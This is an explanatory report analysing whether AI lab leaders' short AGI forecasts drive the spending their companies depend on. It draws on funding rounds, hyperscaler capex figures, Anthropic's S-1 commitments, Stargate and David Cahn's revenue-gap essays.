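# Do AI lab leaders' short AGI forecasts drive the spending their companies depend on?

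## How a forecast could move money, and how to tell whether it did

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run companies, usually called labs, that are trying to build it. All three have publicly forecast that it will exist within years. Such forecasts are called timelines. The labs need computing capacity that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and someone has to pay for much of it before it earns anything. Critics suspect that the forecasts help raise the money. Defenders answer that the forecasts describe real progress and that the labs would have raised the money anyway.

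The forecasts do not all predict the same thing. In a RAND Corporation review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace one common definition to OpenAI's charter: systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Amodei speaks of "powerful AI", and in January 2026 described models that perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields. Google DeepMind researchers have published a scale of levels that uses a system's autonomy as one of its axes. Two leaders who name different years may therefore agree about the technology.

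### Who pays for the computing

Most of the building is done by hyperscalers, the few companies that operate very large data centres. These are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Oracle is often counted as a fifth. Their spending on data centres, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex. FactSet (2026) puts the five companies' combined capex at $95 billion in the 2020 fiscal year and around $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026.

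As recently as March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, covered much of the companies' capex. Bonds helped cover the rest, with about $121 billion issued in 2025, compared with $40 billion in 2020. Free cash flow, the cash left after capex, has been shrinking. The research group Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the five companies' accounts from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found capex growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle's already had and Microsoft's would not until 2028. These are extrapolations, and they do not show how much cash the new data centres will bring in. By June 2026 the five companies had raised $255 billion from outside investors in shares and debt, more than twice the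 total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Labs mostly rent their computing capacity. They raise money from investors and sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over future years. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gave an unusually clear view of such contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic's own customers, however, can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations,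 mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Scaled up to a full year, which the industry calls run-rate revenue, that is about $67 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Anthropic can also draw on investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion in hand.

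Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power are also its shareholders and lenders. A forecast that persuades such a company may help a lab raise money and secure computing capacity at the same time.

Google DeepMind differs because it is part of a hyperscaler. Hassabis has no funding rounds to close, but he does have to compete for a share of the budget of Alphabet, Google's parent. That budget is also under strain. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares Google's 2025 cash flow of $165 billion with planned AI capex of $185 billion for 2026. Alphabet also sells computing to Anthropic, so its capex is a poor measure of the effect of Hassabis's forecasts. He is still a useful comparison because he is a lab leader with a short timeline who has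 less need to impress outside investors.

### Four routes from a forecast to capex

Investors in a lab are buying a share of profits that lie mostly in the future, so the price depends on when those profits arrive. To an investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 16 cents today, and a dollar three years away is worth 58 cents. If a forecast moves the date from ten years away to three, this investor should pay more than three times as much for the same expected profit. The lab then uses the money to make compute commitments, and a hyperscaler builds capacity to meet them. The forecast has this effect only if the investor believes it and did not already hold the same view.

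A lab can also act on its own forecast. Data centres take time to build, so a lab has to order capacity ahead of demand, and a leader who expects far more capable models soon will order more. Amodei has publicly discussed the trade-offs in this decision. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic's business plan assumes a short timeline. Outsiders don't need to share that assumption for the lab to act on it, though suppliers must trust the lab to pay.

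A short AGI forecast can lead rivals to spend more because they fear being late. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk. His example, reported by Fortune (2025), was a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. (Superintelligence, AI that outperforms people, is a higher bar than AGI.) Suppose that overbuilding wastes $200 billion and that being late costs $2 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival exceeds 200/(200 + 2,000), or about 9 percent. A forecast can therefore influence a rival that doubts AGI is near, as long as the rival still considers an early date plausible.

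Two papers offer some support for this beyond Zuckerberg's remarks. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes hyperscalers' capital spending as partly defensive, since a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with labs. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress* presents an economic model in which firms overinvest in their AI just to stay ahead of one another. Neither paper shows that the forecasts of Altman, Amodei or Hassabis cause the fear of falling behind. Zuckerberg may have taken the three-year case from Meta's own researchers, and rivals' products can also cause that fear.

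The last route runs through the shareholders of the hyperscalers, who have to tolerate low or negative free cash flow. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* offers a simple payback condition for them. In each year,

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + operating costs + r × K,

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K the capital invested and r the cost of that capital. With an assumed life of five years, the $490 billion in FactSet's figures requires $98 billion a year in AI revenue before any electricity, staff or financing costs. Shareholders who expect AGI soon can believe in revenue on that scale sooner, and so will put up with a longer wait.

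Share prices give mixed evidence. Meta's shares rose 11.5 percent in after-hours trading in July 2025 while the company signalled sharply higher capex, but Fortune (2025) also reported that revenue rose 22 percent and net income 36 percent that quarter, results that would please shareholders whatever they thought about AGI. By December 2025, Oracle's borrowing had unsettled investors in AI shares generally, and Bank of America expected the company to have negative free cash flow until 2029, according to Fortune (2025). Investors' tolerance for AI spending seems to depend heavily on how much cash a company makes from its other businesses.

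### Explanations that do not need the forecast

Real progress could cause both the forecasts and the spending, if better models convince lab leaders that AGI is close and separately convince everyone else that computing is worth buying. One way to look for this is to check whether stock prices move when a model comes out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by their recent exposure to AI. For 29 releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies' stocks outperformed those of the least exposed by about 1.1 percent over the three trading days around a release, after adjusting for the overall market. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was about 0.3 percent.

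That fits the progress explanation, with reservations. A change in share prices does not show that spending on data centres changed, and executives also talk on release days, so their statements could have moved prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) warns that there was substantial other news in the days around the two Chinese releases it covers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. Part of the reaction concerned claims that R1 had been unusually cheap to train, and progress of that kind can be a reason to buy less computing.

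Customer demand is the simplest explanation for the spending. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300 percent to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from business customers who pay by usage. A company growing that fast needs more computers whatever its chief executive thinks about AGI. But serving customers took less than a third of the computing bill. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for that and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure for research on future models. Zinner's figure for all compute and infrastructure, 55 percent of revenue or about $9 billion, implies a smaller research bill, but the share for serving customers is still under a third. The rest went toward future models, which a company can fund without expecting AGI.

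Demand is even harder to measure at the hyperscalers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest customers. FactSet lists this reliance on a few customers among the group's risks. A lab's order appears as customer demand in a hyperscaler's accounts, even when the money came from investors who bought shares in the lab because they believed a short AGI forecast. Showing that demand explains the spending therefore requires evidence of what the people and businesses using the models spend on them.

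Causation could also run backwards, from spending to forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give this idea a precise form. Their measure of capability is the time horizon developed by the evaluation group METR: the length of software task, timed by how long it takes a human professional, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates over the period, so the model yields

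growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

with c a constant. Halve the growth of compute, and the growth of the time horizon halves as well. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows after about 2028, they find that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033. The simple trend gives 2029.

The model assumes that compute limits research and labour does not, which rules out a surge of progress from AI doing the research. Its authors tested one prediction on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a reasonable fit that they do not consider decisive. If the model is even roughly right, a timeline depends on an unstated assumption about funding, so a lab leader who has just secured a very large amount of compute has an honest reason to name an earlier year.

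Combined with any of the four routes, that creates a loop in which the forecast attracts money, the money buys computing, and the computing brings AGI closer. A forecast is self-fulfilling when people acting on it help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a regular pace, which the semiconductor industry adopted as a planning target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

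The review that Sarma and colleagues published in April 2026 treats capex as an "implicit forecast", because companies that spend more than $300 billion a year have a stake in being correct. No earlier AI boom came close to that scale. But the biggest spenders are often the companies with the boldest timelines, the review notes, so forecasts and spending may reinforce each other without either confirming the other. Fear of a competitor could also explain the spending, as could a shortage of other attractive investments for a few very rich companies. The review still rates capital investment "high" as a signal, on a scale meant to reflect consistency and independence, even though the circularity puts its independence in doubt. Language models did most of the drafting, and people directed and checked it. The argument about circularity is sound, but the review synthesises public literature and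 contains no new data, so the argument still needs to be tested.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between companies | If forecasts lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors fund a lab | Funding rounds, then contracts, follow shorter forecasts | Strong at OpenAI and Anthropic, weak at Google DeepMind | Rounds shrink or valuations fall |
| A lab acts on its own forecast | New contracts follow a change in the leader's view, perhaps before it is public | Labs with nearer dates commit more relative to revenue | New contracts shrink, while old ones still fall due |
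| Rivals fear being late | Capex rises soon after a competitor's forecast or launch | Strongest at companies that are behind and have cash | Little change until the early date stops looking credible |
| Shareholders tolerate low cash flow | Shares hold up when higher capex comes with talk of AGI | Matters most where free cash flow is thin | Shares fall on capex news, and companies trim plans |
| Progress causes both | Forecasts and spending both move after better models appear | Spending follows technical position, whatever leaders predict | Spending falls only if progress has slowed |
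| Customer demand causes spending | Capex follows orders, or expected orders | Spending follows customers, even where leaders avoid talk of AGI | No change while orders grow |
| Spending causes the forecast | Forecasts shorten after large contracts | Leaders with the most computing secured name the nearest dates | The cut in spending comes first |

Timing is the weakest of these tests. A company that expects customers will order data centres years before the revenue appears, so spending that runs ahead of sales is compatible with almost every row. Capex also responds slowly. Much of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in a single year will fall due whatever anyone now believes about AGI, so newly signed contracts are a better measure than current outlays. The most informative periods are those when the explanations predict different spending, such as when prominent forecasts lengthen while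 revenue keeps growing. But continued spending in such a period would count far more against the investor route than against fear of being late, because companies with that fear would change their spending little if the forecasts slipped modestly.

### Sincere, accurate, effective

Arguments about these forecasts often fail to separate whether the speaker believes the forecast, whether it is true, and whether it moves money. These questions are largely independent. A geologist who honestly and correctly reports a large ore body will still raise money for the mine. Likewise, Altman's forecasts could influence investors even if he believes them and they turn out to be true.

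Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, addresses the forecasts' effect, sincerity and accuracy. It states that the leaders' predictions "help justify" the spending on computing hardware, but doesn't test this claim. Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, casts doubt on the leaders' sincerity, saying that businesses have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University has a gentler explanation, that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work at the labs. The labs' leaders would then be sincere but, as a group, too optimistic. The report also cites a survey in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey reflects opinion in early 2025,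 and opinion is weak evidence about a technology that has moved so quickly since.

A forecast can move money through each of these routes even if it is inaccurate. Lab leaders who sign contracts because of their own forecast must believe it, and signing them is fairly good evidence that they do. Investors can respond just as readily to a forecast that the leaders don't believe.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, August 2025) makes the fullest case that vagueness about dates is useful to the labs. Ordinary hype builds around a product and collapses when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" attaches to a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date, so there is never a clear point at which it has failed. AGI is near enough to justify urgent investment but too distant for anyone to check the promise. The paper supports this with Altman's forecast in September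 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", Amodei's "as early as 2026" a month later, and Hassabis's statement in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, and that they let promoters avoid short-term accountability while keeping investment flowing.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a theoretical reading of selected statements and documents. The paper does not measure whether forecasts changed before funding rounds or whether investors responded to them. Its examples come from different people with different targets, so they do not show any one person's date slipping. One example is evidence against slipping dates, because in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, a checkable date that has come steadily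 closer. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which rules out in advance that the forecasts could be accurate. A proper test would compare each leader's dated forecasts with that company's funding rounds and contracts to see whether the dates moved when the company needed money.

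## 2023 to January 2025: short forecasts, large funding rounds and Stargate

The largest hyperscalers had already sharply increased their spending before Altman and Amodei published their best-known forecasts. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta's combined capex rose 63 percent, from $151 billion in 2023 to $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). GDN Online's *Tech megacaps plan to spend more than $300bn in 2025* (2025) cites a lower CNBC figure of $230 billion for 2024, which would still mean growth of about half. Struta (2024) of S&P Global counted almost $59 billion in the third quarter of 2024 alone, with Amazon's capex up 44 percent from a year earlier and Meta's, the slowest to grow, up 21 percent.

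Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September, near the end of that quarter, and Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. Neither essay can explain spending that companies had planned months earlier. Earlier forecasts might explain it, since lab leaders had been talking about short timelines since at least 2023.

The hyperscalers' executives gave reasons for spending that did not depend on a date for AGI. On Alphabet's results call in July 2024, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the industry was about to go from too little capacity to too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". According to the transcript, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he argued that AI would help Search, YouTube and the cloud business at once, and that Alphabet could find other uses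 for surplus equipment. He said customers' use of AI was getting some traction in coding and customer service, but that hard work remained.

Overbuilding costs less if a company can reuse the surplus equipment, as Pichai noted. If it can reuse half, the 9 percent threshold in the earlier illustration falls to 100/(100 + 2,000), or about 5 percent, so the company could justify building with very little confidence in anyone's forecast.

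Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in the same week. NBC DFW, carrying a CNBC report, quotes him as seeing "a meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding. He still called the spending rational, because a company that fell behind would be poorly positioned for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Fortune (2024) reported that he added a practical reason on Meta's results call about a week later. Llama 4, Meta's next model, would probably need almost ten times the computing power of Llama 3, and new data centres take so long to build that he preferred to be early. Ten to fifteen years is not a short timeline, and he had already made the argument without a date for superintelligence before his September 2025 remark added one. Executives have reasons to sound measured in front of shareholders, so their public explanations may leave out what they privately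 expect.

According to Advisor Perspectives (2024), Wall Street "punished" the four companies that summer for spending heavily on AI with too little to show for it. Three months later, executives at all four warned that spending would stay high or rise further in 2025. The companies could pay for much of it from their own cash, so investors' impatience constrained them less than it later did.

### Cahn's $600 billion question

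The best-known attempt to measure how far the spending exceeded revenue is *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn calculates the revenue needed to justify the spending as four times the forecast run-rate revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. He doubles Nvidia's revenue once because chips account for about half the cost of an AI data centre, with the rest going on energy, buildings and backup generators. He doubles it again because the startup or business that rents the computing needs a gross margin of 50 percent.

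He had done the same calculation in September 2023 and got $200 billion. The essay does not include Nvidia's revenue, but dividing each result by four gives it.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's run-rate revenue (implied) | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Full cost of the data centres | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Revenue needed at a 50 percent margin | $200 billion | $600 billion |
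| AI revenue Cahn allowed for (implied) | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| Gap | $125 billion | $500 billion |

The AI revenue that Cahn subtracts is an assumed figure, much larger than actual sales. In 2023 he assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year in new AI revenue, and that six other companies, including Oracle and Tesla, would each earn $5 billion. These add up to $70 billion, close to the $75 billion his gap implies. By his account, OpenAI was far ahead of every other seller of AI in June 2024, and its reported revenue was $3.4 billion. If he had subtracted actual sales, the gap would have been larger than $500 billion.

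The first doubling is the best-supported assumption, since Nvidia used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts in October 2023. The second depends more on the margin chosen. The revenue needed would fall to $400 billion if customers earned a 25 percent margin, and to $300 billion if they only broke even.

Timing makes a larger difference. CNBC reported the $600 billion as annual revenue, but one year's chips can earn money over several years. If they last five years, each year's purchases need to generate $120 billion a year, and the total reaches $600 billion a year only after five years of buying at the same rate. Cahn expects a shorter life. Nvidia's forthcoming B100 chip was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25 percent more money, which would double performance per dollar and make older chips less valuable. If chips last three years, the first year's purchases would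 need to generate $200 billion a year. Spreading the revenue over several years gives companies time to find customers, but even $120 billion a year was far more than AI companies' sales in 2024.

Cahn's calculation also leaves out returns that are not recorded as AI sales. If Alphabet's chips improve its search advertising, for example, the gain is recorded as advertising revenue. But the calculation counts only data centres built around Nvidia's chips, which understates the total cost.

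Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had offered an answer to doubts about returns in May 2024, when she told investors that a cloud provider could earn $5 in rent for every $1 it spent on servers, NBC DFW reports. The provider's customers have to pay that $5, and a startup may be using investors' money to do so.

This arithmetic doesn't show why companies spent the money. The gap would be the same size if they expected AGI soon, expected ordinary software sales in a few years, or feared one another. Cahn offered two explanations. In June he described a "delusion" that AGI was coming tomorrow and that everyone needed to stockpile chips. In July, after Pichai and Zuckerberg had spoken, he wrote on LinkedIn that "game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out) were driving capex. The executives' statements support the July explanation much better. Cahn also expected AI to create a lot of value,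 and thought investors would bear most of the losses from overbuilding.

### Forecasts and funding in autumn 2024

Altman linked AGI to very large sums before he put any date on superintelligence. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, reported in May that Altman was untroubled by the prospect of spending $50 billion a year to build it. Altman later wrote in "The Intelligence Age" that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", adding that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there.

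Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculates that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen. Counted from the date of Altman's essay, the range runs from March 2030 to June 2038, and his hedge allows for a later date. A range this wide is of little use to an investor. At the 20 percent return used earlier, a dollar of profit is worth 37 cents today if it arrives at the start of the range and 8 cents if it arrives at the end. The forecast is also for superintelligence, so it doesn't show how much sooner Altman expected AGI.

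In the same essay, Altman wrote that putting AI into many people's hands meant making computing cheap and abundant, "which requires lots of energy and chips", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman wants to make AI cheaper, admits AI does bring risks*. He warned that AI might otherwise become scarce and cause conflict, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"* (2024). This call for more computing served OpenAI's interests, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast would also have made it.

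On 2 October, nine days after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son, put in $500 million. The press had reported the talks in late August, so the essay cannot have started them, though it could have helped to close the round or raise the valuation. Investors also had new technical progress to consider, because OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September. Investors of this size can question a chief executive directly, so Altman's forecasts may have persuaded them in private, months before he published the essay. If so, the essay's date is weak evidence about whether his forecasts affected the round.

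Amodei's forecast named a nearer date and a more demanding target. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, then set timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after its arrival.

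Amodei's description depends partly on capex, because its millions of copies match the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. He was already assuming that someone would build those clusters, which is a small example of expected spending feeding into a forecast. He also wrote that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which means promoting what you stand to profit from. In November Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, doubling its total to $8 billion. Amazon also sold computing to Anthropic and had been its partner for more than a year, so it had many reasons to invest besides the essay Amodei had published the month before.

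Hassabis gave later dates. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In a podcast interview in January 2025 he estimated three to five years, or 2028 to 2030, for a system with all human cognitive abilities. His forecast had, if anything, shortened, even though he was not raising outside money. Fundraising might still explain why Amodei's date was earlier, but the two dates are not directly comparable, because Amodei was naming the earliest date he thought possible and Hassabis was giving a best guess.

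Labs raised money and signed contracts so often in these years that some forecasts were bound to fall close to a deal by coincidence. If a lab announces a large deal every four months, any forecast will fall within two months of one. Timing can rule out some causes, since an essay published after a contract was signed can't have led to it. Showing that a forecast influenced investment would require investors' own accounts of why they invested, or a pattern over many rounds in which leaders shortened their forecasts only before raising money.

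### Stargate

Altman (2025) was more definite in "Reflections", a post from 5 January 2025, writing that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time quoted the phrase alongside OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. Altman also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 but, as VentureBeat (2025) noted, he gave no date for AGI. He wrote that OpenAI's founders had had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

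Saying that you know how to build something suggests that it mostly needs work and money, which is a convenient message for a company about to seek a great deal of money. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that on 20 January, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told excited followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. If he had wanted as much excitement as possible, he would have let the rumours spread. But denying them did little to hurt his standing with investors, because they could still expect AGI within a few years.

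The next day Altman, Son and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, with $100 billion to be deployed "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the chip designer Arm were technology partners alongside OpenAI. The project's stated aim was AGI. The partners were still finalising their agreements at the time of the announcement.

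Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never thought they could solve, according to Just Security. Altman called Stargate the most important project of the era and said he was thrilled "for AGI to get built here", iClarified (2025) reports. Neither gave a year in these remarks.

Within hours, Elon Musk, then a White House adviser and the owner of a rival AI company, publicly questioned the funding, writing that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman said this was wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a reporter that he could cover his own $80 billion, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank had about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Bloomberg's report in Data Center Knowledge, *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). It also owned about 90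 percent of Arm, a stake worth some $144 billion that it could sell or borrow against.

Data Center Dynamics, citing the technology news site The Information, gives the most specific figures. SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX were expected to add a combined $7 billion. The total of $45 billion was less than half of the "immediate" $100 billion and 9 percent of the full $500 billion. The partners expected to borrow much of the rest. OpenAI had raised about $20 billion in its entire history, some of it as cloud computing credits, so its $19 billion contribution would almost match that. It was losing money and would probably have to sell more shares or borrow to pay.

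The plan was older than either of Altman's essays. The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project, including a supercomputer called Stargate that would launch in 2028. It was unclear whether this was the same venture, according to RTÉ's *Trump announces private-sector $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure* (2025). PBS noted that construction in Texas had also begun before the announcement. This order of events fits a lab acting on its own expectations better than one that publishes a forecast and then seeks funding.

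The $500 billion figure was also a poor guide to what the new company would build. In September 2025 SoftBank (2025) counted more than $400 billion of planned investment under the Stargate name, which by then covered OpenAI's infrastructure projects generally. The joint venture itself had no staff in February 2026, according to Gardizy's *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled* (2026). The Decoder's summary of that report, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* (2026), says the venture was not actively developing any data centres and the partners had spent months arguing over who was responsible for what.

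Son still looks like the clearest case in this period of a funder influenced by a forecast. He spoke of imminent AGI while promising the money, and SoftBank went from a $500 million investment in OpenAI in October to a reported $19 billion for Stargate in January. But Son had announced a plan in December, before Altman posted "Reflections", to invest $100 billion in the United States, and Bloomberg expected Stargate to draw on that money. At the White House he told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided to do this unless you won". That may have been flattery, but investors care about permits, power supplies and political favour. As Arm's main owner, SoftBank also stood to gain from a boom in data centres whether or not AGI arrived.

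In October 2023, almost a year before "The Intelligence Age", Son publicly predicted AGI within ten years, so he already agreed with Altman on the main point. Altman may still have persuaded him that AGI was closer than he had thought, or that OpenAI was the company most likely to build it. Even so, SoftBank's investment is better evidence that an investor's own belief in AGI can lead to spending on data centres than that Altman's forecasts can.

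## February 2025 to February 2026: spending rises while some forecasts lengthen

Until early 2025, spending rose while lab leaders' forecasts stayed short or got shorter, so either could have driven the other. Over the following year, several prominent researchers lengthened their AGI forecasts, but the hyperscalers still spent more.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $359 billion on capex in 2025 and planned about $650 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), which uses Bloomberg's calculations. Meta gave its 2026 figure in late January, and Alphabet and Amazon gave theirs in the first week of February. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* breaks the spending down by company.

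| | 2025 capex | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $135 billion | $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $92 billion | $180 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $125 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $140 billion or more |
| Total | $416 billion | $645 billion or more |

Microsoft accounts for most of the disagreement between these counts. The Decoder puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at $65 billion and reaches a total of only $610 billion for all companies in 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, and companies differ on whether capex includes leased equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* treats leases consistently and adds Oracle, which brings the 2025 total to nearly $500 billion. Capex growth stayed near 70 percent a year and did not dip when forecasts lengthened.

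The companies mostly attributed the increase to demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, cited "strong demand for our existing offerings" along with opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Shareholders were less convinced, and the four companies lost a combined $950 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to The Decoder. Microsoft alone lost $360 billion, partly because it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future sales, according to Fortune (2026). The companies went ahead with their plans anyway, which suggests that their spending was not limited to what talk of AGI could persuade shareholders to accept.

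### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

OpenAI committed far more relative to its size. In 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and reportedly $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, RTÉ reported. A $38 billion deal with Amazon followed in November. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* adds supply agreements with the chip companies AMD and Broadcom, and a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. (Data centres are often measured by the electrical power they draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant.)

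On 6 November, Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in run-rate revenue he expected by the end of 2025.

The investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could make such large spending commitments (Ma, 2025). Altman answered that revenue was growing steeply and called the spending "a forward bet" that the growth would continue (Fortune, 2025). He may have expected that growth because he expected AGI, but he didn't give investors a date for AGI as the reason.

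In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time and expected OpenAI to spend trillions on data centres. The next month Zuckerberg said Meta could live with misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. Both men kept building while publicly accepting that the industry might be overbuilding. Investors also kept funding OpenAI, whose valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $730 billion in February 2026, not counting the $110 billion it raised in the February round.

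The $1.4 trillion was less firm than it sounded. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in early 2026 that the $100 billion investment was "never a commitment". By 20 February OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, when it expected more than $280 billion in revenue (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). If $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over eight years, OpenAI would spend roughly $900 billion by the end of 2030. The plan may have shrunk by a third, or OpenAI may always have meant to spend more in the later years. Either way, Altman had not announced a later date for AGI.

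### Cahn's diverging probabilities

David Cahn, whose 2024 essay had measured the gap between AI spending and revenue, now thought his $600 billion question looked "quaint". His *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. People in the industry were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, while ChatGPT had a little over $12 billion in run-rate revenue and Anthropic a little over $5 billion.

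Cahn imagined two estimates of the probability of AGI. One was implied by total data-centre capex, because investors would pay for so much computing only if they thought AGI fairly likely. The other came from scientists reasoning from first principles. He thought the two were diverging. Leading thinkers were pushing back their AGI forecasts because GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement and the supply of internet text was limiting training, yet companies were spending as if AGI had come closer. He even thought the rush could delay AGI, because labs were hiring researchers out of PhD programmes and concentrating them on one approach.

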